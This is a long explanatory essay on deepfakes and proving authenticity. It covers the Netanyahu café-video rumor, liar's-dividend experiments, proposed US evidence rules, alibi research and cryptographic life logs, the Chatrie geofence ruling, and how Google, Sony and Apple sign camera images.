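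The people who checked the clip reached a different conclusion. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to a design studio's video from September 2025. Two computer scientists at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analyzed his videos, but they read the date on the counter screen as 2026. GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes, found no sign of AI. Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, sent the clip to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams. None of them found significant evidence of manipulation, and they judged the clip "very likely authentic". They attributed the odd pixels around the cup to the contrast between its color and the jacket's, and the smooth skin to a phone's portrait mode.

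On March 16 Netanyahu posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors, and viewers noticed a ring that disappeared for a few frames. On March 17 he appeared with Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador, and held up his hands again. Some people then measured his ears against old photos. Between March 9 and 17 the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms.

More videos didn't help. Hagin blamed confirmation bias, saying that when one clue turned out to be wrong, people moved to the next without asking what the mistake implied about their method. A fairly careful viewer would also have had reason to doubt the new videos, because they all came from Netanyahu's own side, and a government willing to fake one video would be willing to fake four.

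In an invented example, a viewer starts out 10% sure that Netanyahu is dead, and thinks a government hiding his death would release a convincing fake video nine times in ten. One video lowers the 10% to 9%, and further videos from the same office lower it hardly at all. But if the viewer also believes that strange details are three times as likely in a fake as in a real video, one video with a strange detail raises the estimate to 23%, two raise it to 47%, and three raise it to 73%. The factor of three is wrong, because compression often puts strange details into real videos. Independent evidence is much more informative. If the café's staff would have joined a cover-up one time in twenty, their photos lower the estimate from 9% to about 0.5%.

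### What a signed video would have changed

If a phone had signed the café video as it recorded, and Netanyahu's office had published the signed file, fact-checkers could have examined an untouched original instead of a compressed copy. They could have easily answered most of the complaints about coffee and pockets, and a signed time would have dealt with the claim about 2024. This might have saved the analysts a day or two, and chatbots could have checked the signature too.

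The limits of signing are just as clear. The six-finger screenshot would have carried no signature, whatever the press office did. X would probably have stripped the credential from the café clip. That clip also contained a cut, which the editing software would have had to record. A signature does not show who the man in the picture is, and the camera would have belonged to the government accused of lying. In Scientific American's hypothetical case, the forger gets a valid credential by filming the doctored video off a screen with a phone that signs its recordings.

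Signing one video can also cast doubt on unsigned ones. If the café video had been signed but the press briefing three days earlier had not, people might have questioned the briefing.

### Backstop or social practice

If recordings keep people careful about what they say, as Regina Rini argued, people should become less careful when recordings lose their authority. That is roughly what happened with the people who claimed Netanyahu had died. A recording contradicted them about as directly as one can, and many called it fake and carried on.

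Joshua Habgood-Coote argued that this authority always came from social norms, such as the rules photographers and editors follow about staging and retouching. He also thought that proposals for dealing with deepfakes rely too heavily on technology. The café video gives his view a lot of support, because the detectors disagreed with one another and the strongest evidence came from people in a position to know, such as the café's staff and the reporters who had spoken with Netanyahu on March 12.

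Habgood-Coote's reply is weaker on reach. Fact-checkers checked the rumor within a day or so of the screenshot, but it kept growing among people who never read them or didn't care. He could answer that this is a social failure too, since X had put a chatbot and a voting system where an editor might once have been. That seems fair, but it stretches "social practice" so far that almost any failure would support his view.

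Neither account quite fits the skeptics, who still trusted pictures. They trusted a frozen frame over the reporters who had been on the call, in effect using a recording as a backstop against official testimony, as Rini says people do, but they misread the frame. Netanyahu was also unusually easy to check, because he was alive, famous and able to appear again. A protester shot by police cannot post a second video, so Rini's worry is more serious in such cases.

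### How much a false denial gains

The more familiar worry is that a politician caught out by a real recording will call it fake. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues remain the most careful test of whether doing so increases support. They used embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. In one version of the denial, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The table gives the gain in support compared with a politician who stayed silent, in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a medium effect in this kind of research.

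| Scandal shown as | Date | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents did this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Video | November 2022 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first text experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The last cell in the table is the most worrying. By the second survey, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%, but that survey also ran just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and Schiff and colleagues could not tell which mattered. In a further experiment, claiming "misinformation" beat an apology by 0.10 but a plain denial by only 0.06. The second difference could be chance, so the claim may add little to an ordinary false denial.

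Newer work is less reassuring about video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran an experiment in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

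The gap is large, but the study had no group in which the politician said nothing. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so the confession itself presumably explains part of the gap. The paper's analysis fits this, since the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. The viewers had also probably never heard of either politician, and an American voter would have had more information to judge by.

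Fakes that people believe may still do more damage than false denials of real videos. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos hurt an innocent politician's reputation while fake text did not. Simply edited videos did as much harm as AI-generated ones, and fact-checks reduced the harm. Mohamed compared the Sudanese public's reactions to Mubarak Ardol's false denial and to a deepfake, and concluded that the deepfake had fooled relatively more people. Calling a real video fake probably helps the person denying it more now than it did in 2021, but the three video experiments have different designs, so they can't show how much more.

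### Recordings in court

American federal courts require little evidence that a recording is authentic before they let a jury see it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. Typically a witness testifies that the video matches what they saw, or someone who runs a security system explains how it records. Someone who knows a speaker's voice may identify it on tape. The other side can argue that the recording is fake, and the jury decides. Courts have long relied on testimony to support recordings, much as Habgood-Coote would expect.

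This works only if judges and jurors can tell real from fake, or at least know when they can't. Legal scholars Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested that ability in 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance at sorting 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into real and fake. Legal training did not help. People tended to accept synthetic images and audio and to dismiss genuine video, so a witness with real footage may not be believed.

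One proposed remedy is a new Rule 901(c), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes in draft. Whoever challenges a recording would first have to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it is a deepfake. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than today's. The first step would keep lawyers from claiming that every exhibit is a deepfake, but it also risks shutting out poor defendants, the problem that Dashti raised about the International Criminal Court. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose much the same compromise, but would ask the challenger only for a specific reason to suspect AI.

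A second proposal, Rule 707, covers output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. It would hold that output to the same reliability standards as a human expert's testimony. The May draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, and it would presumably apply to a deepfake detector's score if a lawyer offered the score without a witness to explain it.

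Neither rule was in force at the end of November 2026. In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to recommend action on Rule 707, redrafted it, and put off deepfakes to its next meeting. By then it had worked on deepfakes at six meetings in a row. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from the advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) noted that few cases had come up. Ontario may move sooner, as Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure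 rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text of its civil rules on AI evidence and deepfakes was due in November.

The small number of known cases does not show that fakes are rare. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which prosecutors used to obtain an indictment. They later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fake, and the rule-makers learned of it because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

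### Who can afford to check

The French news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the Iran war by April 1, but Chopra, who reports for it, says the fakes have largely outpaced fact-checkers. Only between a fifth and a quarter of those debunks involved AI. A generated video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower collapsing had 10 million views after 20 hours without a Community Note, and more than 12 million by the time one appeared. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, says in its *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) that "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it".

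Three expert teams examined a clip of a prime minister drinking coffee, but most people have no experts to check their footage. On October 20, 2020, Nigerian soldiers fired on unarmed protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and the musician DJ Switch streamed it live on Instagram. Hamilton and Okeowo describe what followed. The army denied having been there, then admitted it. The information minister called DJ Switch a purveyor of fake news, and the authorities froze the bank accounts of nineteen protesters. The protesters had plenty of footage but nobody with the skill and standing to defend it. Four weeks after the shooting, CNN published an investigation that supported the videos and linked bullet casings from the scene to the army's weapons. A year later, the minister was still calling the shooting a "phantom massacre".

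All of this happened before image generators worked well. Hamilton and Okeowo think expensive tools are rarely what such communities need most. They would start with basic skills such as reverse image search, taught in local languages. Some groups told them that elaborate computer reconstructions backfire because using AI to make them leaves audiences more suspicious.

Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have analysts at WITNESS's rapid response service authenticate genuine footage before anyone has questioned it, because they assume somebody will call it AI. This takes up still more of the experts' time.

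## Proving where you were with a life log

Investigators can check a fake of a public event against footage that other people took. A fake of one person alone in a parked car gives them much less to compare, so the accused has to fall back on an alibi. Innocent people are bad at providing alibis, which is the best argument for keeping a life log.

### A certified alibi for sale

*Deep Fakes* starts from a worst case in which fakes are cheap to make, detectors are slow and the law does little to deter forgers. People who can prove where they were and what they said and did at a given time are then safer than people who can't. Chesney and Citron therefore predicted a profitable new service, "immutable life logs or authentication trails", that would let the victim of a fake produce a certified alibi. Nobody, including the customer, could change an entry in an immutable log after it was recorded.

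A full life-logging service would track a customer's movements, film their surroundings and perhaps keep their conversations and messages. Chesney and Citron thought vendors might leave out sound, because some American states make it a crime to record a conversation unless everyone in it agrees. Phones already recorded location in 2019, but a business record that puts a device in a general area is much weaker evidence than video of a person at an exact spot, saying and doing particular things.

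An alibi also has to reach the people who saw the fake, which may be the hardest part of the plan. Chesney and Citron thought the victim could rarely manage this alone, so the vendor would need agreements with many social media companies, which would quickly check complaints against the log. Fact-checkers answered the rumor of Netanyahu's death within about a day, but it kept growing, so a platform would have to show the alibi to everyone who had seen the clip. Platforms would also find it easier to deal with one or two vendors than with fifty, and those vendors would become very powerful.

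The first customers for life logs would be politicians, celebrities and others who depend on a fragile reputation. Chesney and Citron doubted that many private people would give up so much privacy. But they expected more than a few organizations to consider requiring trackers for some employees, both to protect against fakes and to catch misconduct. They compared this to the cameras that police forces first put in patrol cars and then on officers. An employee told that the tracker is for their own protection can't easily refuse it without seeming to have something to hide.

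*Deep Fakes* predicts the service without necessarily endorsing it, as Kristen Eichensehr noted when she reviewed a draft for Jotwell in 2018. The paper urges caution and calls the likely social cost "profound", though it says widespread logging might do more good than harm if laws protected the data. People who refused to log would lose much of their privacy anyway, because the people around them would be recording. The vendor would be tempted to sell some of its data. Police with a valid warrant would come across offenses they weren't looking for, including other people's, and legal but embarrassing facts that they could use as leverage.

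Eichensehr also worried that hackers could steal or alter a log, and that alteration would be worse for an owner who needed an alibi. The idea of life logs reminded her of Dave Eggers' novel *The Circle*, in which politicians wear streaming cameras to win trust and other people are then pressured to do the same.

### How well innocent people prove where they were

In 2004 the psychologists Elizabeth Olson and Gary Wells asked 252 people to play detective and judge 12 kinds of alibi, which combined physical proof and witnesses of different strengths. They classed physical proof as stronger if it was harder to forge or borrow, and witnesses as stronger if they had less reason to lie for the suspect. Physical proof outweighed witnesses by more than Olson and Wells had expected. Even a cash receipt helped an alibi more than the word of a disinterested acquaintance, according to Nieuwkamp, Horselenberg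 and van Koppen's *True and false alibis among prisoners and their detection by police detectives*. Researchers now call physical proof strong if it ties the suspect to a particular place at a particular time. Security footage does that, but a receipt shows only the place and usually the time, since anyone could have paid.

Few innocent people have strong proof of where they were. In a 2012 study, Olson and Charman asked 255 students to say where they were at four times and gave them 48 hours to find evidence. The students got 36% of their alibis wrong and had to change the story or the evidence. Most of the alibis still rested on weak proof. Lab Manager's *Faulty Memories of Our Past Whereabouts* describes a more direct test, in which an app tracked 51 volunteers for a month. They too were wrong about where they had been roughly 36% of the time.

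An honest mistake in an alibi can look like a lie. *You don't know* (Nieuwkamp, Horselenberg and van Koppen, 2023) cites a survey in which about 80% of detectives thought a suspect who changed an alibi was being deceptive.

The Dutch group's earlier research found that only 3% of people who had committed no offense could present strong evidence for their alibis. *Where I was and how I will prove it* (Nieuwkamp, 2018) puts the share with a credible alibi at 2%, though detectives in that study also wanted the story to stay unchanged. *Seeking empathy in an alibi* (Snook, 2013) cites Olson and Wells, who found that 9% had strong physical evidence and 6% had a disinterested witness. By any of these figures, more than 90% of innocent people know of no strong physical proof of where they were. Some were presumably recorded by a security camera without realizing it, and a diligent detective could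 find the footage before the shop erased it.

People imprisoned for crimes they didn't commit had similar trouble. Heath, Stein and Afiouni (2021), in *"But I Wasn't There!" The Alibis of DNA Exonerees*, examined 377 Americans cleared by DNA tests. About 65% had offered an alibi, mostly on the word of friends and family, and only about 10% had physical evidence for it. Even an honest police witness may not be enough. Dion Harrell, one of the exonerees, said he had been playing basketball with friends, including a police detective who testified for him, and the jury convicted him anyway. These cases can't show how often true alibis fail, because suspects with good footage usually never reach trial.

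When the proof for an alibi is weak, investigators can't reliably tell from the story whether it is true. Nieuwkamp and colleagues asked 50 recently arrested men in a Dutch remand prison to write either a true or an invented alibi for a day before their arrest. Of the 49 who did, 20 claimed to have been at home. Liars offered witnesses and receipts about as often as truth-tellers did. When police detectives and students tried to tell the true alibis from the false ones, neither group got more than 60% right.

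The researchers ranked each kind of proof by how hard it is to fake, and put security footage at the top because it was hard to alter. Cheap fabrication makes it harder for the accused to prove where they were. If a suspect produces a video of himself in a bar today, people can say it was generated, and a receipt is even easier to fake.

A fake can also make witnesses stop supporting the accused. Heath and colleagues recount an experiment in which volunteers had vouched that another person never left the room. When that person denied a theft, 95% of the volunteers stood by their statement. When the experimenters told them that the person had confessed, only 45% did. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* reports that people's written support for an alibi also weakened after they learned of evidence against the suspect. A convincing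 fake video would probably affect friends in the same way, but it would at least leave the contents of a log unchanged.

### Building the log

Suppose a wearable device saves a record every two minutes, which makes 720 a day. The record might hold coordinates and a few seconds of video. The device computes a fingerprint of each record, as a signing camera does for a photo, but it includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation:

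fingerprint 7 = H(record 7, fingerprint 6)

H is a hash function, the public formula that computes the fingerprints. Changing record 7 changes fingerprint 7 and every fingerprint after it.

The owner could still rewrite a record and recompute the whole chain. To prevent this, the device sends the day's last fingerprint to an outside service, which signs it with the date or posts it on a public ledger (Chesney and Citron had a blockchain in mind). The service never sees the video. If the owner edits Tuesday's record on Friday, Tuesday's last fingerprint will no longer match the one the service received on Tuesday night.

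That timestamp proves that the records existed by Tuesday night, but the owner could have staged them in March. So the device should also mix into each record an unpredictable number that a public source has just published. The record must then have been created after the number appeared and before the service signed the fingerprint.

The log's main advantage over a receipt is that a person whom the police question on Friday can't use it to fabricate an alibi for Tuesday. Someone who plans a crime can still prepare an alibi by feeding generated video into the device while committing the crime, and the chain would preserve the fake unaltered. Device attestation makes this harder, but pointing a genuine camera at a good screen defeats that check too.

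The owner may need to reveal one hour without the rest of the day. To allow this, the software can combine the 720 fingerprints in pairs, rather than in a simple chain, then combine the results in pairs until one fingerprint stands for the whole day. To prove that a single record belongs to that day, the owner shows the record and about ten other fingerprints, because ten doublings cover 720 records. Each record also needs random padding, or an investigator could compute the fingerprint of "at the clinic, 3:10 p.m." and look for a match.

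A liar could keep two logs, one on the phone in their pocket and one on a phone left at home, and later produce whichever helps. Both would pass every check. Preventing this requires limiting each person to one log, which probably means registering customers under their legal names.

A company that stores a customer's life log can testify that the customer never altered it, which makes the company the disinterested witness that most innocent people lack. It can also hand the log to anyone with the right paperwork. A log kept at home is safer from such disclosure, but a skeptical court then has to trust the device and its timestamps instead of a company's testimony.

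### What a perfect log leaves open

Even a flawless log shows only where a device was, which may not be where its owner was. The table compares some records people might use, starting with those that already exist for millions of people.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone mast data | The phone's area, to between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, about 101 times a day | Who had the phone, and where in the area |
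| Google's Location History | The phone's position to about 20 meters, about 720 times a day | Who had the phone |
| Named transit card | The stations and minutes of entry and exit | Who carried the card |
| Vehicle cameras | What was around the car | Where the driver went on foot |
| Worn camera | What was in front of the wearer | Who wore it, and what happened behind them |

Nieuwkamp and colleagues tested transit card records as alibi evidence by asking Dutch detectives and members of the public to imagine a robbery at a station shop at 10:05 and four suspects who all claimed to have been on a train to Amsterdam. One had no support for the claim, and another had a ticket collector who recognized him. A third had records from a card with his name and photo, showing that it entered one station at 9:20 and left the other at 10:31. The fourth knew that somebody had pulled the emergency brake,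 which the railway had never made public. Participants found his knowledge as convincing as the ticket collector's support. Across the group's three experiments, people found some physical evidence officially rated "strong" more believable than other evidence with the same rating. That seems sensible, since someone else could have carried the card, while knowledge of the emergency brake is harder to pass on.

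An owner can make the log better proof by adding sensors, such as a watch that checks the wearer's pulse or a camera that regularly photographs their face, but each one also makes the log more intrusive.

Many fakes carry no date. An alibi can rebut a clip that places someone in a particular hotel on a particular night, but it doesn't help much against a fake voice recording of the same person insulting their voters at some unknown time. Suppose a log covers 23 hours of every day, sound included. It can rebut about 96% of accusations that name an hour, but the undated recording could come from any of the 365 hours missing from last year. To refute it, the owner needs a complete record of everything they said, which is the part of a log that recording laws make hardest to keep. A fabricated sexual video can also humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, so an alibi repairs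 only some of the damage.

### Two alibis from 2025

In September 2025 a police sergeant came to Chrisanna Elser's door in Denver and accused her of stealing a $25 package in the neighboring town of Bow Mar. On the day of the theft, license plate cameras made by Flock had recorded her green Rivian truck in the town for 17 minutes around noon, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Elser told CBS News that the sergeant soon said he had video of her taking the package.

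Phone location would have been poor proof because she really had driven through Bow Mar. She used footage from the truck's cameras instead, according to Electrek's *Rivian's onboard cameras save owner from a false accusation by police* (2025). But the sergeant refused to look at her evidence and yelled at her on the phone, according to *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman* by 404 Media, which obtained his body camera footage. In November, town officials said they would discipline him, The Colorado Sun reported.

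In February 2025 a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. Two months later, after a facial recognition match, the police arrested Trevis Williams of New York, who is 6 feet 2. Data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time of the incident, according to The New York Times (2025), but he still spent two days in jail, as Cranmore (2025) reported in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*.

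In both cases the accused had better evidence than almost anyone in the alibi studies, and the police had reason to look for it before acting. A log shortens a dispute only if the other side is willing to examine it. Chesney and Citron saw the same problem on social media, which is why the vendor they described needed agreements with the platforms.

In both cases, the police drew a wrong conclusion from genuine surveillance, so the pressure to keep an alibi came from being watched, not from fakes. Elser's proof came from cameras that are sold with the truck for parking and deterring thieves, not from an alibi service. People also buy other products that resemble a life log for ordinary reasons. AI pendants record conversations and turn them into notes, camera glasses take pictures while the wearer's hands are busy, and dashcams help drivers win arguments with insurers. Police body cameras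 match the 2019 prediction more closely, since an employer requires them and they both protect and monitor the wearer.

Constant recording is spreading for reasons that have little to do with fabrication, and the certified alibi has so far been a lucky by-product. But once detectives know that most new cars film their surroundings, a driver who has no footage may have to explain why, even though the driver never chose to keep a log and may not know how to switch the cameras on.

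### When the police open the log

In May 2019 a robber escaped with $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Security footage seemed to show him talking on a phone, but the police could learn nothing more. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* explains that this reverses a normal investigation, because the police start without a suspect.

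The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how the warrant worked. Google first produced anonymized data for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. That circle covers about 17 acres, and a church stood next door to the credit union. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements, both inside and outside the circle, for the remaining phones. They narrowed it again, and Google gave them identifying information for three people. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left toward a residential neighborhood right after it. A grand jury charged him.

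The data came from Location History, a service that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on, often with a warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Some users treated it as a personal journal. In effect, Chatrie had kept a life log that was better evidence of his whereabouts than most alibis in the research, and it placed him at the credit union.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search when they acquired his data, so the constitutional limits on searches applied. Lower courts had disagreed about whether a few hours of data was too little to count. In 2018 the Court had already protected longer records held by phone companies, and *Deep Fakes* had suggested, based on that ruling, that police would probably need a warrant to search a life-log database. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence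 Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the new question was whether the same protection covers a few hours of data held by a company that builds phone software. The justices thought Location History deserved at least as much protection because it is more precise, can estimate which floor of a building a phone is on, and belongs to the user in a way that phone-mast data does not.

That helps people who keep logs, but the protection is limited. The police in this case had a warrant, and the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. A judge can still order a company to open a life log. The ruling also doesn't cover a log that its owner volunteers to clear their name, and a detective who is given the log for Tuesday afternoon may well ask about Tuesday evening. A log stored on the owner's phone is available to anyone who can seize and unlock the phone, whether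 lawfully or, in countries where officers do not ask a judge, unlawfully.

*Lifelogging under fascism* (2025), an essay by the technologist Ben Werdmuller, notes that American law enforcement can also obtain a person's data from a service provider without involving that person. The provider may choose to warn a customer about a civil subpoena but won't do so for a criminal one. Werdmuller adds that governments often avoid the courts by buying data from companies. For years he had recorded thousands of visits to bars and restaurants with a location-sharing app, and he stopped when Donald Trump began a second term.

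Some innocent people have secrets to protect too. In his thesis, Nieuwkamp gives the example of a man who lies to the police to hide a mistress. A log would correct his false alibi, but it would also reveal the affair to the police, and perhaps to everyone in the courtroom.

### Recording for one's own protection

Werdmuller still sees a use for logs as a defense against the authorities. He draws on an idea associated with the Canadian engineer Steve Mann, who wore cameras and computers of his own design for decades. Mann used the word "sousveillance", or watching from below, for members of the public recording those in power, as when a bystander films an arrest. If the police control the only footage, they can turn off a body camera or delete a file. *Lifelogging under fascism* argues that this would stop working if everyone had their own footage.

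In 2002, FBI agents questioned the American artist Hasan Elahi about terrorism after a false tip, and they cleared him only after months of interviews. He then began publishing his whereabouts on a public website, along with many photographs of airports, meals and toilets. He reasoned that nobody needs to spy on a man who reports everything, and that so much dull detail is hard to use. This argument is attractive to people who have nothing dangerous to hide and whose friends have nothing to hide either. But if someone meets sources or undocumented relatives, those dull details are what an investigator wants, and software can now process years of them in an afternoon.

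Werdmuller's device would log its owner's life, encrypt everything with a key the owner controls, and copy the encrypted data to cloud storage through a phone. The owner could release footage to people chosen in advance, such as relatives, a civil liberties group or a newsroom. If the police detained the owner first, a set number of trusted people, perhaps three or five, could agree to release the footage from their own devices. The system would permanently record every release to discourage abuse. The design would be open, so any manufacturer could build the device and outsiders could audit it.

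The shared release is a solved mathematical problem. Suppose any two of several friends should be able to open the log together. The software writes the key as a number, marks it on the vertical axis of a graph, and draws a straight line with a random slope through it. Each friend receives a different point on the line. A friend with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Any two friends can combine their points to find the line, and so the key. To require three friends, the software uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

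Requiring more friends to open the log makes it harder to force open but less likely to open when the owner needs it. Suppose the owner has five friends, each with an 80% chance of being reachable and willing in an emergency. If all five must act, they will release the footage 33% of the time, and if any three are enough, 94%. If someone has a 10% chance of bullying each friend into cooperating, they could open a log that needs three friends less than 1% of the time, and one that needs two friends 8% of the time. These figures assume that the friends succeed or fail independently. But friends who go to the same protest can be arrested together, and anyone with the owner's contact list can guess who they are, so a careful owner would pick people in different cities who don't know each other.

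Encryption also doesn't stop the police, an employer or a suspicious spouse from demanding the footage. Peppet's objection to privacy as control applies here, since a person who holds the only key can no longer say that the footage doesn't exist, and refusing to share it looks worse than having no log. It would help if the device deleted footage after a few days unless the owner saved it, but an alibi often concerns a day weeks earlier, as it did for Williams.

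A life log also records people who have not consented to it, such as friends at dinner or strangers at a clinic. If the owner or the trustees release an hour of footage from a demonstration to prove that an arrest was unlawful, they also give the police the faces of other people who were there.

An open design lets owners inspect and change a device's software, so they can trust the device more, but a court has more reason to doubt its footage. Chesney and Citron's vendor solves this by locking the customer out. Under Werdmuller's open design, manufacturers could sign approved versions of the software, and the device could prove which version it is running. Somebody would then have to decide which versions to approve, and owners running unapproved ones would still have to ask people to take their word for it.

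## Proving that a picture came from a camera

A court has reason to doubt a life log if its owner can change the software. Likewise, a signature on a picture is weak evidence if the photographer could have put it on a fake. In 2025 and 2026, Google, Sony and Apple each offered a way to show that a picture came from a camera, and all three work by denying the owner access to some part of the device.

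### One photo, from the shutter to the reader

Suppose the woman at the flooded bridge has a phone that follows the C2PA standard. The phone's sensor records the light as a grid of raw numbers. Software fills in the missing colors, corrects the brightness, often blends several frames, and compresses the result into an ordinary picture file. A typical C2PA camera signs the picture only after this processing.

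The software first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They might record that a camera captured the image and give the phone's model, the time and the place. Another assertion holds a fingerprint of the picture, which ties the others to the pixels. Without it, a forger could copy true assertions from one file into another.

The fingerprint can't cover the whole file, because the finished credential will sit inside the file. If the file is 3,000,000 bytes and the credential takes up 20,000, the software computes the fingerprint from the other 2,980,000 and notes which bytes it skipped. C2PA calls the skipped part the exclusion range. A camera maker may also exclude other data, such as the location, so that the owner can delete it later without breaking the signature.

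Next, the software gathers the fingerprints of all the assertions into one document, the claim, and signs it with the private key. If someone later changes an assertion, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the claim, and changing the claim makes the signature invalid. The claim, assertions, signature and certificate together form a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential.

The phone can also send the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the current time and signs the combination. This optional step helps because certificates expire. If the phone's certificate expires in 2027, an archivist in 2030 can still accept the photo, as long as a trusted timestamp shows that the phone signed it in 2026.

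The woman sends her photo to a newspaper, where an editor crops and brightens it. If the editing program supports C2PA, it adds a second manifest that lists both changes, contains a fingerprint of the new version and points back to the first manifest. The program signs the second manifest with its own key. A reader can follow the chain back to the phone but has to trust that every program along the way recorded its edits accurately. Apple (2026) criticizes this part of the standard because someone who tampers with one program can mislead everyone further down the chain, and readers have no way to notice.

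Finally, a reader opens the picture in a validator, software that checks credentials. According to Microsoft's study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the validator checks the signature, the trust list and the fingerprint, as the newspaper editor's software did in the first bridge example. But the assertions are only as reliable as the signer. If a forger can get a recognized key to sign a generated picture, the picture can carry a statement that a camera captured it, and the validator will accept that statement.

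### Three ways to guard the key

Google's Pixel phones keep the signing key in a separate security chip so that nobody can copy it. The chip signs what the camera app sends it, so Google also uses device attestation to check that the app and the operating system are genuine. The security researcher David Buchanan (2026) explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that attestation covers whether somebody has unlocked the software that starts the phone, whether the operating system is the maker's own, and whether the phone has the latest security update. Google's servers refuse to issue keys to an unlocked phone. C2PA rates products by how well they protect the signing process, and the Pixel's camera app has the highest rating C2PA has defined so far.

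Sony's cameras sign still pictures in C2PA's format at the moment of capture. They also record information that, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, lets the company verify that the camera faced a real three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. The photographer can upload the picture to a Sony service, Camera Verify, and receive a report with a link to post online or send to a client. The photographer chooses most of what the report shows, and can prove the history of an edited picture without publishing the original. The depth check probably makes it harder for whistleblowers to authenticate photos of leaked letters, because letters are flat.

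Apple thinks the other makers sign too late, after the pixels have left the sensor and passed through a lot of software. Someone who controls that software, or feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, can get a fake signed. Apple therefore put a key in the image sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. When the owner switches on Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where it cannot alter the pixels, and it signs the raw data before passing it on. Apple calls the result a "secure digital negative".

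Software must process raw sensor data before anyone can view it as a photo, and that processing is another chance to tamper. If the owner wants a viewable copy, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data on them. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, process the image and return it as a reference image signed by Apple. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. The owner also keeps an ordinary photo and can edit it freely, but anything erased from it stays visible in the reference image.

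In *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) wondered why the picture had to leave the phone at all. Apple's reason is that an attacker may have taken over the phone. According to Apple's announcement, quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), outside experts can examine the software that the servers run.

Apple places the time of capture between two signed time tokens, much as a good life log would. The phone fetches a token about every 15 minutes, keeps the newest, and requests another after the photo. If the two tokens read 2:00 and 2:11, the owner took the photo between those times. A phone without a connection adds the later token when it is back online, so the photo is still usable but the interval is wider. If a government cuts mobile service at 8 a.m. and restores it at 9 p.m., the tokens prove only that a photo of a noon shooting was taken sometime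 in those 13 hours.

| | Google Pixel | Sony | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a valid result shows | Google's camera app signed the file on a phone that passed attestation | A Sony camera took the picture, apparently of a solid subject | An iPhone sensor captured these pixels between two known times |
| What is optional | The location (the app signs by default) | The paid license, the report, and most of what the report shows | The mode itself, and making a viewable copy |
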